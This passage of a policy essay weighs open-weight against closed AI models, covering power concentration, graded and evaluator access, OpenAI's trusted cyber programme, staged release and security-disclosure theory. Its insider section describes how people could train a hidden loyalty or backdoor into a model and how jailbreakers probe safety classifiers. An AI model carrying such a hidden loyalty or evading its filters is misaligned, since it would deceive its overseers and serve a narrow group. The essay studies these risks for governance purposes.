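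Developers still have reason to keep a classifier's weights secret, because an attacker with a private copy could test requests against it, unseen, until one got through. But developers sometimes demand more secrecy than this argument justifies, as Anthropic did when it required confidentiality about jailbreaks it had already fixed.

The July 2026 open letter in support of open weights, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), objects that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Embedded evaluators would help with undetected failures, but not much after a model has been stolen.

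### Who makes the argument

Brockman and Amodei run companies that sell closed models, and free alternatives threaten that business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competitors. It also notes that Amodei's warnings about his own company's models helped prompt the American ban on them, which was bad for sales.

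OpenAI has interests on both sides. When it released two open-weight models in August 2025, Brockman called the release "complementary" to its other products, according to Fortune (2025). Commercial motives can also favour openness. In a 2022 email that Willison (2026) reproduced from court records, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that releasing a small open model would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

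The view also has supporters who don't sell models, including the writer Sebastian Mallaby and most of the 2023 paper's authors, who worked at universities and research institutes. In *The OpenAI Shock*, Mallaby compares people who love open-weight models to early aviators who enjoyed flying without air-traffic control, and says "we have to trade convenience for safety". But air-traffic controllers don't usually work for an airline, so his comparison supports control by an independent body better than control by developers.

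## The case against leaving control of outputs in few hands

Whoever decides what an AI system may produce for millions of people has power over all of them, even if they only want to stop attacks. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that advised developers to hold back some highly capable models, has since called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies when he spoke to Hall in September 2026 for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He doubted that restricting American developers would keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. An essay from Chatham House, a British research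 institute, calls concentrated power a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access can reduce.

Control could go wrong because the people in charge make a mistake, because someone puts pressure on them, or because they abuse it themselves.

### Howard's essay

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most powerful models. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee its users will do no harm. A regulator who demands such a guarantee has to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff still have the full model, which they can study, fine-tune and use to build better ones. Howard argues that this difference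 in access becomes dangerous if AI becomes very powerful.

Howard expected the gap to attract people who want power. Some would steal the weights through bribery or blackmail, and others would seek jobs at the companies or government departments that control access. The restrictions would then bind mainly the law-abiding public. He preferred to regulate how people use AI by holding them liable for harm, securing places such as chemical laboratories, and making operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

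Parts of the essay are now out of date. Howard thought that many large companies could afford to train their own powerful model, because GPT-4 had cost perhaps $100 million. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, which leaves fewer possible competitors. Howard also believed there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that by June 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on new models. This weakens his timetable but supports his prediction that companies with full access would use their models to pull further ahead.

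### Mistakes that reach everyone

A developer that can correct a closed model for every user at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. Trying another provider protects people only if that provider doesn't make the same mistake.

Suppose five providers each refuse a legitimate request with probability 0.1, and their mistakes are independent. All five refuse with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. If they share one policy, all five refuse once in ten cases, and asking a second provider doesn't help. Even if they follow a common rule in only a tenth of cases and decide independently in the rest, the probability that all five refuse is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or about one in a hundred, which is about a thousand times higher than if they always decided independently.

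Real providers are probably somewhere between these extremes, because they face similar laws and similar embarrassment if something goes wrong. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, it had to send real attack code to the hosted models, and the companies couldn't tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Any cautious provider might refuse such a request. Two competing companies also refused requests from Ng's team. These cases suggest that providers make some of the same mistakes, but can't show how often.

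Variety among providers spares legitimate users many refusals, but by the same arithmetic it gives malicious users more chances. If each of five independent providers has a 10% chance of wrongly answering a harmful request, the chance that at least one answers it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five shared one policy, the chance would be 10%.

A shared safeguard also fails everywhere at once when someone finds a way around it. Howard cites Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that such uniformity may worsen security, and that a handful of companies would end up deciding what speech is acceptable. The July 2026 open letter that Microsoft published likewise describes reliance on a few closed models as creating "single points of failure".

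### Pressure on the people who decide

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Howard feared that licensing would cause this, because newcomers would need permission to compete and officials without technical knowledge would defer to the companies they oversee. He quoted Marietje Schaake, a policy expert at Stanford, who imagined the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers and that banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

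David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement to Axios, quoted in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) said that some American measures might help OpenAI and Anthropic compete for advantage while doing very little to govern what the technology can do.

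Governments can also change the rules to suit themselves. If a handful of companies decide what AI may say, a government that wants different answers needs to persuade or threaten only those few. The American order that halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a state can intervene against a closed model.

Open-weight models are harder for a government to control directly, but it can still put pressure on the businesses that use them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described one method in a thread of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full. Ball, whose employer competes with Chinese open-weight models, guessed that the Trump administration would have agencies issue vague warnings about them. A warning "needn't be that well justified", Ball wrote, because the risk of trouble with regulators would be enough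 to deter companies.

### Insiders

Restrictions on the public don't automatically bind the people who run the system. Uren notes that OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers have good reasons to do this when they measure dangerous abilities, but it means their staff can use the strongest models without the usual refusals.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most extreme form of abuse, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group might no longer need them. A leader could replace staff with systems that openly obey only the leader, or keep exclusive use of abilities such as hacking and weapons design.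 Insiders could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally for everyone else but serves the insiders when it matters. Such a model might pass the loyalty on if it helped to build its successors. The argument concerns future systems, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup.

A much milder case of insiders exempting themselves arose in June 2026, when Anthropic blocked outsiders from using Fable 5 for frontier AI development while its own researchers used the model for that purpose. It hid the restriction at first, then disclosed it after an outcry but kept it in place. Anthropic said it wanted to deny an advantage to foreign adversaries. Transformer points out that sincere caution and a desire to entrench one's own power can lead to the same actions, and prefers to ask who should decide. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard argued that a leading company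 that wants AI to slow down should stop its own staff from using its best model for frontier development.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that also bind insiders, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful abilities among several independent parties. Developers could do all of this without publishing weights. Publication would end a company's exclusive access, but it wouldn't reliably expose a hidden loyalty, because the methods for finding one are still imperfect. It would also let other people add loyalties to their own copies and distribute those copies.

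### Criminals, competitors and a public alternative

Dispersing power also gives more of it to people who abuse it, including those who use open-weight image generators to make sexual abuse imagery of children. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Tech Brew (2024) that such images also hinder rescues, because police can't tell which pictures show real children and their capacity won't grow tenfold to match the volume. Howard's answer to misuse is that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use powerful models to protect one another. That may work against a cyberattack, which defenders can stop, but it works less well against abuse images, which are harmful in themselves.

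Concentration also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Artzi suggests that a stable group of large companies may be simpler to regulate, and that victims may want a liable party to turn to. He grants that closed models' refusals are not foolproof, but compares the difference between open and closed models to that between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet.

Konwinski takes these dangers seriously and rejects "openness at all costs", but he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", however thoughtful the people at the leading companies may be. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to state-of-the-art models. He admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would also need rules on who may take part, so someone would still control access, though perhaps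 someone more accountable to the public.

Another reply is that competition already disperses control. In July 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, ranked eight leading developers in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, and five were American: Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta and Google. A customer who dislikes one company's rules can try another. Having that choice helps with mistakes and with a single company's commercial motives. It helps less when one government pressures all five companies, and hardly at all against insiders at a company that is far ahead.

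*Open for Business* (2023), a paper on the political economy of open AI, found that even the most open systems do not by themselves ensure democratic access or meaningful competition. People who download a very large model still need expensive hardware, and many have to rent it from big technology companies.

### Would the state take over?

Ball's July thread argues that open models could themselves lead to concentrated control, by the state. He argued that open-weight models discourage investment in AI because any company with the hardware can host them, so competition keeps prices low and leaves less money for training the next model. If private developers can't recover their costs, the state may have to pay. Ball called one probable outcome "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure, and described this future as a "dystopian hellscape". He wrote that while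 in government he had met many people who wanted a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

Lambert agreed that open models cut closed developers' profits and would slow investment. He welcomed this because it would give society more time and more people a say. He still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies, and he thought the comparison with communism was inaccurate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value.

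Ball gave no figures to show that private funding would disappear, but some supporters of openness do want public money. Konwinski asks for public investment in his commons, and the July letter calls for policymakers to expand startups' access to computing power. A state that paid for open models couldn't control the copies people had downloaded, but it could influence the training data and decide whether a next version was made. China's government may already have some of this power. Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models, and Uren cites reports that Beijing was considering restricting their export.

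### Commercial interests

Companies that sell closed models have the most to lose from free alternatives. In June 2026, in a passage Willison reproduced, Ball explained that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese models threatened to turn America's best models into expensive niche products. According to Uren, an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

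Chip makers gain from having more customers. If thousands of businesses run their own models, Nvidia depends less on a few big developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, and AMD and Intel signed the July letter alongside Nvidia. Hosting companies such as Together AI and CoreWeave, which also signed, can rent out machines to run open-weight models without training any themselves. Businesses that build products on AI want to avoid depending on one supplier. Konwinski and Stoica have a stake too, since they co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company that signed the letter.

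For Chinese developers, giving away the weights is partly a way to win customers. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company needed to be open "right now for people to use our models". Moonshot AI had another practical reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then serve the customers it can't. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

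Even people who hold a good deal of power over AI now express fear of its concentration. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive did so in August 2026. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that the industry's rival letters about openness and safety point towards the same future.

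Lambert argues that a new model's danger is hard to judge because its maker has an incentive to exaggerate what it can do, and competitors have an incentive to exaggerate its risks. He wants governments and other independent bodies to build up their own ability to test models, with the urgency of Operation Warp Speed.

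## The case for graded access

A developer can allow the independent testing that Lambert wants without giving everyone the same access. Supporters of graded access would have the developer keep the weights and vary how much access others get. An evaluator might read a model's activations, and a hospital's security team might get answers that the model refuses to give the public.

Supporters of graded access argue that a classifier cannot always tell from a request's wording whether the sender means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send before repairing the code and a thief before breaking in. The AI developer therefore needs to know something about the sender. Let q be the probability that the sender means harm, B the benefit of answering an honest sender and H the harm of answering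 a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm on average if (1 − q)B > qH, or equivalently q < B/(B + H). If H is 99 times B, q must be below 1%. The developer should then refuse such requests from the general public if 5% of them are malicious, but answer them from a verified group if 0.1% are.

By the same formula, a more dangerous model should go to fewer people. If the harm rises to 9,999 times the benefit, the limit falls to one in 10,000, and the same verified group no longer qualifies. In practice nobody knows these numbers well, so developers have to judge how much they can learn about a person's intentions from a particular check.

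### Inspection without release

With remote white-box access, an examiner writes an analysis and sends it to the developer's machines, which run the model, record the activations or gradients the analysis needs, and return the results. With on-site access, the examiner does the same work in the developer's building.

Neither arrangement protects the weights completely. Suppose one part of a model multiplies a list of d activations by a grid of weights, W. An examiner who saw the list before and after the multiplication for d sufficiently different texts could solve for W. Real models are more complicated, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help someone recover parts of a model, or even its weights. A developer can lower this risk by limiting how much raw data leaves its machines. For instance, it could tell the examiner how accurately a detector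 found dangerous knowledge without handing over the activations.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model before its release, along with a version that has no refusal training. They can also read the model's written reasoning and turn off its filters. The developer tells them which sensitive subjects the training data covered and gives them at least 20 business days to do their work. This provides only basic assurance, because evaluators will probably miss weaknesses that aren't obvious. If they ask a question 1,000 times and never get a dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous answers to that question is below about 3 in 1,000.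 The developer's design secrets are fairly safe at this level, though a malicious evaluator could use the version without refusal training to prepare a cyberattack.

Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, the probabilities of possible tokens, and the classifiers' verdicts on each request. This makes rare failures easier to find and gives evaluators a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. But evaluators could also leak more, including details of the model's design and notes on weaknesses in the classifiers, which criminals would find useful. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer this level now.

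Access Level 3 adds full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, along with complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days for the evaluation. It should give the most accurate results, but it also carries the greatest risk that someone will reconstruct the model. The evidence for its benefits comes from models whose weights were already available. Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. They relied on public information, so companies may have granted such access without disclosing it.

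More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. A model can contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and evaluators who can only ask the model questions will struggle to find it even if they have seen all the training data. Deep access is also of limited use to a team that has only a week.

Auditors in other industries already handle secrets under similar conditions. Companies give them temporary accounts, record which files they open and escort them around the building. Charnock and colleagues expect such measures to contain most of the risk. Developers could eventually use secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an evaluator can test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the test. Enclaves are still inefficient for very large computations and require both sides to be online at the same time.

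### What the rules require

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

The code doesn't define "appropriate" in detail. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean at least Access Level 1. On their reading, companies should let evaluators test the versions with the fewest safeguards and allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations, compared with the week or less that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. They match Access Level 2 to the code's phrase "the state of the art" and Access Level 3 to "more innovative" methods. If they are right, a company can sign the code without having to show outsiders its model's activations. They acknowledge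 that others may read the code differently.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. As signed, the act does not give evaluators a right of access.

### Trusted access for defenders

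OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, offers graded access to people who use a model in their security work. In April the company expanded it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

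Individual applicants must pass a government ID check run by the identity-verification company Persona. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small login device containing a secret that can't be copied. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona verifies organisations that apply, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. Organisations in the Red tier must make staff log in through a central company system. By default, those that use the GPT-6 Cyber model through the programming interface can connect only from approved internet addresses.

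Account security matters because criminals have good reason to steal verified accounts. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 5% among 50 accounts and 63% among 1,000.

The table shows the main differences between the tiers, as OpenAI describes them.

| Tier | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol, an earlier general model | GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general model | Specialised cyber models |
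|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

With fewer refusals, defenders can analyse malicious software, sort through reported vulnerabilities and check that a repair works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems among the activities that safeguards still block for verified users.

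The specialised models have become more powerful as well as more permissive. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, introduced in May, mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. It found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Admitting the wrong person to the programme therefore does more damage than in May. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get the model at first.

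OpenAI gives more detail about how it admits people than about what it records about them. Automated classifiers look for suspicious activity, and GPT-6 Cyber sends the company more frequent check-ins when a user requests high-risk work. Some business customers use an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI keeps from their requests. OpenAI warned in April that these customers might face limits on its permissive models because it couldn't see how they used them. It now generally requires them to set up an additional system, called Private Safety Processing, for Red access through the API. Security teams have good reason to want privacy, since their requests may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their own systems, but a developer that keeps no records will find it harder to spot misuse.

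This conflict became public in the autumn. OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

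### Matching access to defenders

The wider strategy, which policy researchers call differential access, is to distribute AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A developer first assesses what a model can do, then considers how securely each group of defenders could use it and how many other people depend on that group.

The developer can promote access to low-risk abilities by publishing the weights or paying for defenders to adopt the tools. It can manage access to riskier abilities through identity checks and monitoring, as OpenAI does. It can deny the most dangerous abilities to everyone except a few selected defenders.

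The choice is difficult for an organisation like a small hospital, which many people depend on but which may not have the staff to use a powerful model or keep an intruder out of its account. The developer or a government could run the model on the hospital's behalf and test its defences, so that the hospital benefits without getting access. Or the developer could give access to the company that writes the hospital's software, whose repairs would also protect its other customers. Either approach costs more than checking identities, because someone has to do the work for defenders who can't do it themselves.

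### Staged release

Under staged release, a model starts closed and becomes more open as it passes tests. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. For models too risky to publish, they suggest either letting researchers experiment in controlled environments without getting the weights, or letting only approved researchers download the model. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already restrict access to approved researchers.

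A developer could justify moving to the next stage with a safety case, which states a precise claim about safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for it. For public release, the claim has to hold even after someone removes the safeguards.

A convincing test would start by removing the model's refusals, fine-tuning it on relevant material and giving it the tools an attacker might use. Evaluators would then compare how often people complete a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for one, with the new model and with what is already available. The difference between the two success rates estimates the marginal risk for that task. The test needs enough participants for a small measured difference to rule out a large real one, and it needs to cover the tasks that matter most.

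The conclusion also has to remain true for years, because people will keep their copies while fine-tuning methods and the software around models improve. Evaluators should therefore allow a margin for what attackers will learn later. But an unchanged model may also become safer to release once defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities it can find.

Staged release works best while the developer can still withdraw access. The developer can close an interface, but it can't recover weights that leak after it shares them with approved researchers, as LLaMA's did. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never become safe enough for any form of open release.

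Even a well-designed test binds only the developers that agree to it. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that the May update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger Anthropic had identified, so they don't prove that R1 was equally risky, but the comparison shows why a common standard would be useful. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model that summer, citing safety concerns, but it did so under an internal framework that no outside body oversaw.

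### Who chooses the insiders

Graded access leaves much power with whoever sets the grades. In April OpenAI rejected the idea that it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria. Yet the factors it now considers include whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is largely a matter of judgement. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also chooses between countries. Daybreak isn't available in every region, while *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving the alliance's communications agency access to advanced cyber models.

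Evaluators depend on developers in a similar way. Even a company that grants deep access can invite a different team next time if it dislikes one team's findings. Rules about activations and business days won't prevent this unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators, or outsiders have a right to apply and appeal.

Small teams have particular trouble getting access. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. An independent researcher who studies methods of attack can normally get only Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest models. A small charity without security staff might need an outside security service, but OpenAI bars members from using their access to provide such services to outside customers and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

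The checks can also exclude people who belong in the programme. A member since April wrote in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, that their work email address wasn't eligible for the required security setting, and that verification then failed on a new personal account. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has admitted that it removed access from some Blue accounts because of its own technical error. Those members had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

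In September, OpenAI offered smaller defenders $1 billion in credits to reduce the cost of access, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers can request subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though the company doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model. Teams that can't afford the service may benefit from the credits, but they still need OpenAI's approval to use it.

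Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much good a restricted model does. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines the public figures on the model's search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833. The figures don't show how many findings were real security flaws, how many were duplicates, or how long people spent checking them.

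Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla on Firefox, using Claude Opus 4.6, shows why those details matter. Of the 112 reports the company submitted, 22 were vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all the reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 if an expert charging $100 to $250 an hour spent between half an hour and two hours on each. This hypothetical calculation suggests that checking reports can cost as much as searching for vulnerabilities. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may have to do this work unpaid.

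Partners can confirm some of the benefits. Mozilla later reported that Mythos had identified 271 bugs for a single version of Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues think that a larger trusted group, such as OpenAI's, creates more opportunities to compare organisations but won't automatically produce reliable figures. They want developers to publish the number of reports submitted and accepted, the hours spent reviewing them and the cost of failed runs. Developers could release these totals without revealing how to exploit the flaws or admitting anyone else to the programme.

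## When openness helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same access, so its effect on misuse depends on which group can do more with it. Developers who give users different levels of access are trying to give defenders more than attackers. Security specialists argued over who benefits more from openness long before language models existed, first about ciphers and then about software, and people on both sides of the AI debate borrow their arguments.

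### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers' distrust of secrecy goes back to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the second rule requires that a system work without secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it "without causing trouble". The only secret is the key, a value that users can remember and change. If the enemy captures the cipher, the army can keep using it with new keys.

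Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows their methods, but he did not tell them to publish those methods. He also did not claim that strangers who read a design will find and report its flaws, an idea that the open-source software movement made popular much later. Petitcolas draws the broader lesson from Kerckhoffs's rules that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

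By this standard, a closed model's weights are a poor secret. Changing a stolen cipher key stops the thief from reading new messages, but training a new model doesn't make the stolen one any less capable. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a reason for developers not to rely on the secrecy of weights alone, but it is not a reason to release the weights.

### Anderson's model of testing

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, asked whether access to a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. He found that under ideal conditions it helps both equally.

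His argument starts with how testing removes bugs. Suppose a random test triggers a particular bug with probability ε, and programmers fix each bug as soon as a test triggers it. After t tests the bug is still there with probability of about e^(−εt), so it adds ε × e^(−εt) to the chance that the next test fails. Common bugs disappear early, while very rare ones survive but seldom cause a failure. Most of the trouble at any moment comes from bugs with ε close to 1/t. In a large program, whose bugs range from common to extremely rare, the contributions add up to roughly

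E ≈ K/t

where E is the probability that the next test fails and K depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

If K is 1 and each test takes an hour, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in 10,000 hours. An attacker who tries inputs at random therefore needs about 10,000 hours to find a way in. If publishing the source code makes every bug five times easier to find, the defenders achieve in 10,000 hours what would have taken 50,000 without it, so the remaining bugs are five times rarer. But the attacker also searches five times faster, and again needs about 10,000 hours.

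More generally, if defenders search at speed d and attackers at speed a, an attacker's average search lasts (d × t)/(a × K). The table applies this formula to a program that has had 10,000 hours of defensive testing.

| Who searches five times faster | Attacker's average search |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders and attackers | 10,000 hours |
| Only defenders | 50,000 hours |
| Only attackers | 2,000 hours |

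Letting outside auditors examine a closed model's activations, without releasing its weights, is meant to speed up only the defenders. In Anderson's model, this is better for defenders than publication or secrecy, as long as the auditors don't leak what they learn and the developer fixes what they find.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson limited his equivalence result to an ideal world. A later version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, sets out the assumptions behind it: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent of one another, people discover them at random, and programmers fix them immediately. Most of these assumptions fail in real systems, so openness may still make a difference in practice.

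Fixes are often slow. Anderson cites research showing that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame. Until users install a fix, publication mainly helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of real attacks, found that full disclosure of a software flaw made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets than limited disclosure did. Yet Anderson found that companies tended to keep quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act, so some threat of disclosure may be necessary.

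Finding one bug also often leads people to related ones. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the industry had studied. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and others soon found so many more that the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away people who might have found the weakness earlier, when it was cheaper to fix.

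People also don't search for flaws at random. Anderson observes that hostile testers usually find more than evaluators paid by the vendor. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who couldn't get it legally put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. Anderson's observation supports letting independent testers attack a developer's safeguards, as the safe harbour proposals would.

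Anderson's most worrying example is a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. Fixing those 1,000 bugs lengthens the attacker's average search from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

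A language model's refusals may resemble this program, because there are practically unlimited ways to word a harmful request. If so, even many outsiders reporting successful wordings one at a time will barely slow an attacker. Their reports help more if each one leads the developer to a fix that covers a whole group of requests.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor, began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while American posters in the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships". On the Full Disclosure mailing list, he wrote that he was asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography.

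His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts information into four categories by how much its disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain, such as facts in any library | Open source, such as a program's code that many experts can improve |
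| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military, such as the position of a base's booby traps | Information sharing, such as a warning that explains a new attack |

Swire then explains why computer security often favours disclosure. A booby trap works best against the first soldier who comes near it. But attackers can, with little effort, try thousands of times to break through a firewall or into a mass-market program, and they can learn from each attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing how a secret defence works, the chance that the secret survives 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

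A chatbot faces the same kind of repeated attack, so a developer shouldn't expect the details of its filters to stay secret for long. Banning suspicious accounts at least makes each attempt take more effort.

According to the Wiki's summary, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing the attackers, and nobody can order them to install a fix. The hospitals, schools and small companies that criminals attack with AI meet all three conditions. An army meets none of them, and neither does the developer of a closed model, which can brief chosen auditors privately and install the fix itself. Swire's model therefore suggests that warnings about how criminals are using AI should go out widely, while developers could report flaws in their own safeguards privately at first.

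The model can't be used to estimate how large these effects are. Swire ranks his variables as high or low, without numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes. Two people who disagree about how much a set of weights would help a criminal will classify it differently.

### Why AI may differ from software

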